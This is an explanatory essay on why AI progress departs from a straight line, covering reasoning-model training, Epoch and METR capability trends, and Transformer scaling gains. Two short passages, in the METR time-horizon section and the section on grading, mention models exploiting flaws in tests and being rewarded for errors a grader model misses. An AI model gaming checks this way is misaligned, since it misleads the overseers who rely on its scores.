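# Why AI progress does not follow a straight line from laboratory to product

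## From research result to everyday use: what "not linear" means

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can mean that computer systems become more capable at tasks people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing a program or reading a contract. It can also mean that more people and organisations use those systems, or use them for more of their work. Popular accounts often describe both as a single, steady sequence in which researchers find a method, a company builds it into a product, and the public takes up the product.

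Researchers doubted that innovation follows a straight line long before current AI systems existed. In *An Overview of Innovation*, written in the mid-1980s, the engineer Kline and the economist Rosenberg objected to models of innovation as a "smooth, well-behaved linear process". They argued that an invention has to pass both a technical and a commercial test, and that the market keeps changing while the engineers work. Applied to AI, their argument means that the path from laboratory to product depends both on technical advances whose timing nobody can predict well and on the decisions of developers, regulators, courts, buyers and users.

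### How developers build, run and test a model

Most leading AI systems today are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next token in a text with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further on other signals, for instance by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

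Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and running takes about 2 × N FLOP per token. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts just those.) Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer with that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so training takes as much calculation as about 30 billion such answers. The developer pays for training once but pays for running the model every time someone uses it, so a laboratory can sometimes afford to demonstrate a method but not to offer it to millions of people.

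A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or track progress over time. Once models solve nearly every task, the score has little room to rise, so progress seems to stop even though it continues. The tasks may also differ from the work they stand for. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on joint work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of the bar exam. An AI system can pass it, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan also notes that a model may complete a task on one run but fail it too often to be reliable.

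### Result, capability, release and use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to everyday use into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes invention as the basic scientific or engineering act, innovation as making a useful tool out of it, and diffusion as the social processes by which the tool spreads. In Narayanan's software example, language models are the invention and a code editor with a built-in language model is the innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such editors to make simple apps for themselves, and continues into a slower phase, adaptation, in which people and institutions reorganise what they do around the tool.

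Charts of AI progress are easier to read if invention is also divided into research results and capabilities. A research result is a finding about a method, for example that a model writes better code after being rewarded for programs that pass their tests. The finding may come from a model too small to be useful. A capability is what a particular model can do when tested, whether or not anyone outside the company can buy it. Release is when the developer lets outsiders use the model or a feature, here the code editor. Regular use begins when a stated share of possible users work with the editor every week.

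The four stages happen at different times, and each has its own measure. Narayanan pairs capabilities with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (which compare what people achieve with and without a product), early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. Benchmark scores and survey percentages are in different units, so measuring the lag between capability and early adoption requires first choosing a threshold on each.

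AI use seems to be spreading very fast when measured by the number of users but only modestly when measured by hours of use, which is part of the reason researchers still dispute how slow diffusion is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, puts the share of US employees who use AI at work at 40%, twice the figure for 2023. Narayanan cites a similar 40% for US adults, but only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

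A product can offer a new capability long before most of its users take it up. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and ChatGPT users at first had to select one themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone was using these models nearly a year after their first release. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose a model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the rise more to the product's design than to any leap in what the models could do.

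### Four departures from a straight line

"Not linear" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The table tracks a hypothetical measure, the length in hours of the longest programming task a model can finish, starting at one hour.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
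| Exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Change of slope after year 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| One-off jump during year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Branch: tested capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Branch: best product on sale | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a fixed factor in each period, while linear growth adds a fixed amount. If a quantity y doubles every d years, then y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + (t/d) × log 2, which is the equation of a straight line. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. People who call AI progress steady usually mean that it follows a straight line on this kind of scale.

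A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of growth. In the table, the doubling time falls from a year to six months after year 2. A one-off jump raises the level once without changing the rate. Here, a new method quadruples the measure during year 3, on top of the usual doubling. Both rows reach 64 hours in year 4, so an observer with only that year's figure could not tell which had happened, yet by year 7 the two paths would differ by a factor of eight. Analysts face the same difficulty with real series such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of attempts.

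The last departure is a branch, where a capability exists but reaches no product. In the table, tested capability keeps doubling while the best product on sale stays at two hours, perhaps because the developer judges the newer models too risky or too expensive to run. A curve through the capability scores does not show this gap. Branches are common in the history of technology. Kline and Rosenberg note that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market. Thomas Edison's first invention was a device for counting votes in Congress almost instantly, but several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted. Concorde did enter passenger service, but its fuel costs per passenger mile were at least 15 times those of a Boeing 747, and few travellers would pay the premium to save a few hours.

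### Three claims that evidence could refute

The thesis of joint causes breaks into three claims.

**Technical advances change the trend at dates that are hard to foresee.** An analyst can test this by fitting a trend to the data before some date, checking whether later results depart from it, and checking whether forecasters predicted the date. The claim is wrong if there are no such departures or if forecasters regularly predict them. Some evidence already counts against it. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a sketch of the years to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold a very different view of AI's future, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". This evidence is relevant but weak, since it is a single forecast that people remember because it came true.

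**Social decisions determine what developers release and what people use.** If so, capabilities that score alike on tests should reach people at different times, depending on price, law, design and demand. Forecasts of social effects should also be less accurate than forecasts of capability. This was true of Kokotajlo's forecasts, and Kokotajlo later conceded that the social ones overall got even the direction wrong. Kline and Rosenberg cite a count of more than a thousand successful innovations, of which almost three-quarters started from a perceived market need and only one-quarter from a perceived technical opportunity. The count leaves out failures, so it cannot show that starting from demand makes success more likely, but it does suggest that engineers rarely decide alone what to develop.

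**Research and use change each other.** Progress is not linear in this sense if use and rules affect later research, and if new capabilities change what people want and what lawmakers permit. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training against itself. The work behind Waymo's cars goes back about 20 years, because developers evaluate each stage in painstaking field trials. Research can run far ahead of use when a system can practise in simulation, but slow adoption holds back research when progress depends on lessons from real use. Oil is an older example of influence in both directions. Petroleum was a source of light until the internal-combustion engine made it a source of power, and the growth of the car industry then stimulated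 new refining methods.

### Two rival readings

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the public swings every few months between believing that AI is "hitting a wall" and excitement about some breakthrough. Behind this volatility he sees "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Many teams make many advances, and their sum can grow at a steady rate even if nobody can predict when each one will come. A short commentary, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, likens this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which its supporters have reinterpreted so that it still holds. The comparison weakens the case for a smooth trend if supporters choose their measure after seeing the data, but less so if a measure they fixed beforehand stays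 on trend. Even a perfectly smooth capability trend would not determine which models developers release or who uses them.

The other reading is that technology alone sets the course. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives fix which technologies humanity develops, and in roughly what order. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In their phrase, the tech tree is "discovered, not forged". Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, working an ocean apart without knowing of each other. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. For AI, they estimate that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model first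 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that societies can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Much of this disagreement is about timescale. A two-year gap between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it is negligible in the history of civilisation, but long for a firm or a regulator. The cases of simultaneous invention also concern what inventors found, so they offer little evidence about the price, the form or the rules under which people later used it.

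Older scholarship on the social shaping of technology addressed the same question using other machines. Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), pointed out that the straight line appears only in hindsight. Makers in the 1880s sold some of the bicycles that later histories treat as dead ends, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which those histories treat as a step towards the successful design, failed commercially. Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, found that technology and society influence each other. *Momentum*, a short account of his theory, explains that a large technical system gathers momentum as it grows, because its early choices shape the organisation around it and make a change of direction expensive. On that view, the Mechanize essay describes old technologies better than young ones.

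## How a new training method changed the rate of progress

The training method behind reasoning models is probably the best candidate for a recent technical advance that changed the course of AI. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, and its main rivals followed within six months. Several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the same time. Researchers still disagree about how much of that acceleration is real and how much of it is due to the training method.

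### Training on answers that software can check

A language model trained only to predict text imitates what people write, and people rarely write down all their working, including false starts. To produce a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model's own attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. On checkable tasks, the reward comes from an automatic test, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or a program runs correctly.

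1. The training software gives the model a problem and collects several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker gives each attempt a mark of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the working.
3. The software compares each mark with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below.
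4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the text of the successful attempts becomes slightly more likely and the text of the failed ones slightly less likely, in proportion to those differences.
5. The cycle starts again with another problem, many thousands of times over.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used this kind of group comparison to train its model R1, but also divided the differences by the spread of the marks. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because habits such as splitting a problem into parts or going back to check a result become more common as attempts that contain them succeed more often. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experimental version that learned to reason from such rewards alone. During training, this version's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew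 longer, although DeepSeek had set no target length.

The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, because every mark then equals the average. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success in only about 8% of rounds. The starting model must therefore already be able to succeed occasionally, which may be one reason the method produced gains only after years of ordinary training on ever more text.

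### Paying for accuracy with longer answers

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is. If it has to answer at once, it can do only a few tokens' worth of calculation. Writing out intermediate steps allows it to do more, and to use the result of one step as the input to the next. Each request then costs more, since a 20,000-token answer takes about 20 times as much calculation as a 1,000-token one.

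In a simplified example, a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, so it gets all ten right in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If it uses extra calculation to reread its work and repair half of its errors, each step is right 95% of the time and the success rate rises to 60%. A second rereading that repairs half of the remaining errors raises it to 78%, and a third to 88%. Each rereading takes about as much calculation as the last but adds less. Real models gain less, since a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

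A reasoning model's capability depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists some models' scores by setting, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "64k thinking", which allows about 64,000 tokens for reasoning. A developer can sell the same model at several levels of effort and price, so a customer who pays for little effort may never see the capability measured in tests.

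### From OpenAI to the other laboratories

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The release dates and Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
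| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 |
| Magistral Small | Mistral AI | 10 June 2025 | 134.2 |

DeepSeek's R1 came 130 days after o1-preview and scored higher. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, but DeepSeek published a description of its own and let anyone download R1's parameters, so later entrants had much less to work out for themselves. The quick succession somewhat resembles the simultaneous inventions that Barnett and colleagues collected, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI's rivals knew from September that the approach worked, and a laboratory can decide where to spend its money from that knowledge alone.

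### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the broadest statistical test of whether progress sped up. It covers four metrics. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The other two are indices that Epoch built, one from several sets of competition and research-level maths problems and one from results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

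Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. Here y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight on each side of the bend | One change of rate, at a date the data choose |
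| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Acceleration set by the exponent p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t approaches t₀ |

A more flexible curve will nearly always match past data better, even when the extra flexibility only captures noise. Epoch therefore tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to results up to a certain date, measured its prediction errors on later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions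 each time. One version used only models that set a new record, and another filled in daily values so that a cluster of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

On three of the four metrics, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. Splitting reasoning models from the rest performed best across those three. The split shows a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, then a trend about two to three times as steep as the one for other models. Epoch AI's separate ECI figures put the slopes at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best of the others. Individual scores also show the jump. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model released that month, scored 132.7. That gap of about 4 points equals about eight months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year.

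WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. Models get only five tries to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could easily be missed.

Epoch's evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than its evidence about the form the acceleration took. On any one metric, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch says it cannot give a precise growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent statistical analysis, reaches a similar conclusion about time horizons, because four reasonable models fit the past data equally well but give sharply different forecasts.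 The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. An analyst using it to predict a later model's score has to know whether that model reasons at length, and in early 2024 nobody outside the laboratories could know when such models would arrive or how good they would be.

### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The model could not have caused that acceleration unless its developer was already using it. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, the month after the release.

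Part of the gap may come from how analysts fit a bend. Suppose the ECI jumped by 4 points in September 2024 and its slope rose from 6 to 14 points a year at the same time. A continuous line cannot show a jump, so the best fit tends to put the bend earlier. If x is the time in years after September 2024, the old and new lines meet where 6x = 14x + 4, which gives x = −0.5, or March 2024. If Epoch's earlier fit used a continuous line, a jump in September would produce a bend around April.

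This does not settle the matter, because progress also sped up among models that do not reason at length, and long answers cannot explain that. In Epoch AI's list, the highest score among these models rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then reached 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a gain of 10 points in less than eleven months. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time.

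Reinforcement learning might explain it, since developers can use the method on non-reasoning models too. When DeepSeek updated its non-reasoning model V3 in March 2025, it credited techniques from R1's training, and the model's ECI rose from 133.1 to 137.1. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models are not clearly distinct from other models. Over the same few months, developers spent more compute on running models, used more reinforcement learning after the main training, and had models write out their reasoning, so a comparison of release dates cannot separate the effects of these changes.

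Comparing closely related models shows the effect of the training more clearly. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model and released them 25 days apart, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher, as much as non-reasoning models gained in about 13 months. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. Epoch's 90% uncertainty ranges do not overlap in either pair. Size, release date and developer can hardly account for these gaps, so training a model to reason at length raised its scores substantially.

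These pairs are evidence for the jump but provide little evidence about the steeper slope afterwards. A steeper slope requires something that keeps growing, most likely spending on reinforcement learning itself. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total cost, but another tenfold increase nearly doubles it. If this explanation is right, the faster trend will last only until reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the total cost.

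Even people who expected the method misjudged its effect. In August 2025, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* seeing fairly strong arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, but there was no very large jump.

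### METR's time horizons

METR's measure deserves a closer look, because it uses a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it as a way to express AI capability in terms of human work. METR first pays skilled professionals, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or security, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model then makes six attempts at every task. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases in which a model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then fits a curve of this form:

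P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. It does not cleanly separate tasks the model can do from tasks it can't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

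By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, which by March seemed much too low. In May METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

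METR's update of 20 November 2026 added longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's January forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks, so noise at the top of the old scale may partly explain the alarm in March.

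A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with little more than threefold under METR's older estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier version of the task set, had already put the growth at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. The November figure does not yet show that slowdown, but a trend fitted to several years of data would be slow to show one.

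### Why the gains concentrate where answers can be checked

Models did worse in November on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on work that is hard to score, so models are behind on such tasks but still improving.

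Reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of attempts, each of which must be graded. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but if an expert needed ten minutes to grade each attempt, a million attempts would take about 83 working years. Some grades also come too late to be useful, since it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers can train a second model to do the grading, but the first is then rewarded for whatever the second scores highly, including answers with errors that the second fails to detect.

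Being easy to check is not enough to make progress on a task accelerate. Software can also score WeirdML V2, yet that metric showed no acceleration. Developers also seem to have to train on similar tasks, and they have strong commercial reasons to choose programming. All three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

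Tasks that software can mark are convenient for testing as well as good for training. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks marked this way favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. METR's own findings partly support this, as it reports that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when they are scored on the whole of the work instead of on a few automatic checks.

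METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, which would suggest that the pattern extends beyond software. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI newsletter, replies that these trends are not independent confirmations, because in many of those fields people guessed how long the tasks would take instead of timing anyone, and because the laboratories tune their models for all of the benchmarks. The objection does weaken the case that progress is equally fast everywhere, but it does not affect the results in programming, where METR has most of its human timings.

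### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal progress?

To say that progress has accelerated, an analyst needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the scores do not show how much better. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years look like steady progress. Squaring them gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which looks like acceleration, even though the order of the models is the same.

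The ECI depends on an assumption of this kind. Epoch estimates the capability C of each model and the difficulty D of each benchmark together, from the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α is the steepness of the benchmark. When α is 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Another S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks that this choice alone makes only a minor difference. The more serious problem, in Lewis's view, is that the ECI treats the curve as having the same shape on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching, at a time when the benchmarks themselves were changing.

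In 2024 researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. By Lewis's estimate, these separate strong models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. METR's task set has a similar change, from very short software actions to longer, more complex tasks. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as models moved from one kind of test to the other. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark without such a change, shows no acceleration. If Lewis is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same distortion could affect both.

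Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It does fit the fact that the scores of non-reasoning models also began to rise faster in 2024, since any model entering the same range of scores would seem to speed up. It casts less doubt on the comparisons between R1 and V3 or between the two Qwen3 models, whose scores come from the same period and roughly the same range. A mix of tests that favours reasoning could still widen the gaps between these models. The size of the change in slope is therefore much less certain than the advantage of reasoning models on tasks like those in these benchmarks.

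A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. Lewis notes that METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate growth in the years when the best models were crossing that range, but it cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon had already reached about an hour.

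### How errors in human timings affect the trend

Time horizon estimates depend on accurate human times, which are least reliable for the longest tasks because few people have attempted them and METR sometimes relies on an expert's guess. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) suggested that allowing for noise in the human times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, although anything from no change to a 60% reduction was possible. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40% but made little difference for most other models.

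A reanalysis of 29 November 2026 suggests that such errors matter far more for the horizons than for their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, stopped treating the human times as exact and carried their uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

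- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The two results can differ so much because the chart uses a logarithmic scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor k, every model's horizon is also wrong by k. That adds log k to each point on the chart, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 either way would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current doubling time, the same error would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

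An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler acknowledges not having ruled out one such error. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them sooner than the people who timed the easier tasks could have. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

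## Why some architectural advances pay off only at large scale

Reinforcement learning changes how developers train a model. Other advances change the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. The most important of these is the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and which almost every leading language model still uses in some form. Its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute, so forecasters can't sum it up in one number, such as a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for training.

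### How the Transformer differs from an LSTM

Before the Transformer, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer needs each summary before it can calculate the next, so extra processors do not reduce the number of sequential steps. A 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 steps. The summary also loses detail. If a name near the start of the passage matters at the end, the summary has to retain it through hundreds of updates.

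Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running summary with an operation called attention, which connects each token directly to the earlier ones:

1. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, which gives a score for how relevant that token is.
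3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", a model using attention can give "keys" most of the weight when it predicts "are", although "cabinet" is closer. The formula for attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors, d is the length of each key vector, and softmax turns the scaled scores QKᵀ/√d into weights.

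Within a Transformer layer, the result for one token doesn't depend on the result for another. The whole text is available during training, so the hardware can process all of its tokens at once, although a Transformer still generates its answers one token at a time. The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

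The Transformer's first results were in translation. On English to German, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The previous best was 26.4, from a group of models that took about three times as much computation to train. On English to French, the larger Transformer scored 41.8, compared with a previous best of 41.3, and took about a fiftieth of the computation to train.

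Later tests on ordinary text suggest that Transformers outperform LSTMs because they make better use of long preceding context. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start as well as the Transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of the budget

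The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an older one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat this gain as a function f(C) of the compute C that the older method uses. The new method then reaches the same error with compute C/f(C).

The function follows from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute, size and training data. Text is never fully predictable, so the error has a floor. The part above the floor usually shrinks as a power of compute. Suppose it is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one, and let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old:

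b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

Only the last factor depends on the budget. If the two exponents are equal, that factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget for as long as both power laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a scaling exponent of α = 0.067 for LSTMs and β = 0.093 for Transformers. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's compute advantage by 10^(1 − α/β), or about 1.9. At an error of 3.4 above the floor, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. Reducing that error to 2.5 multiplies the LSTM's compute by (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, and the Transformer's by (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27. The gap widens by a factor of 98/27, from 7.9 to about 28. Gundlach and colleagues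 report 29; the difference is due to rounding.

### Smaller improvements that overlap

The same team tested which other changes since 2012 had reduced the compute needed for training. They ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
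|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 |

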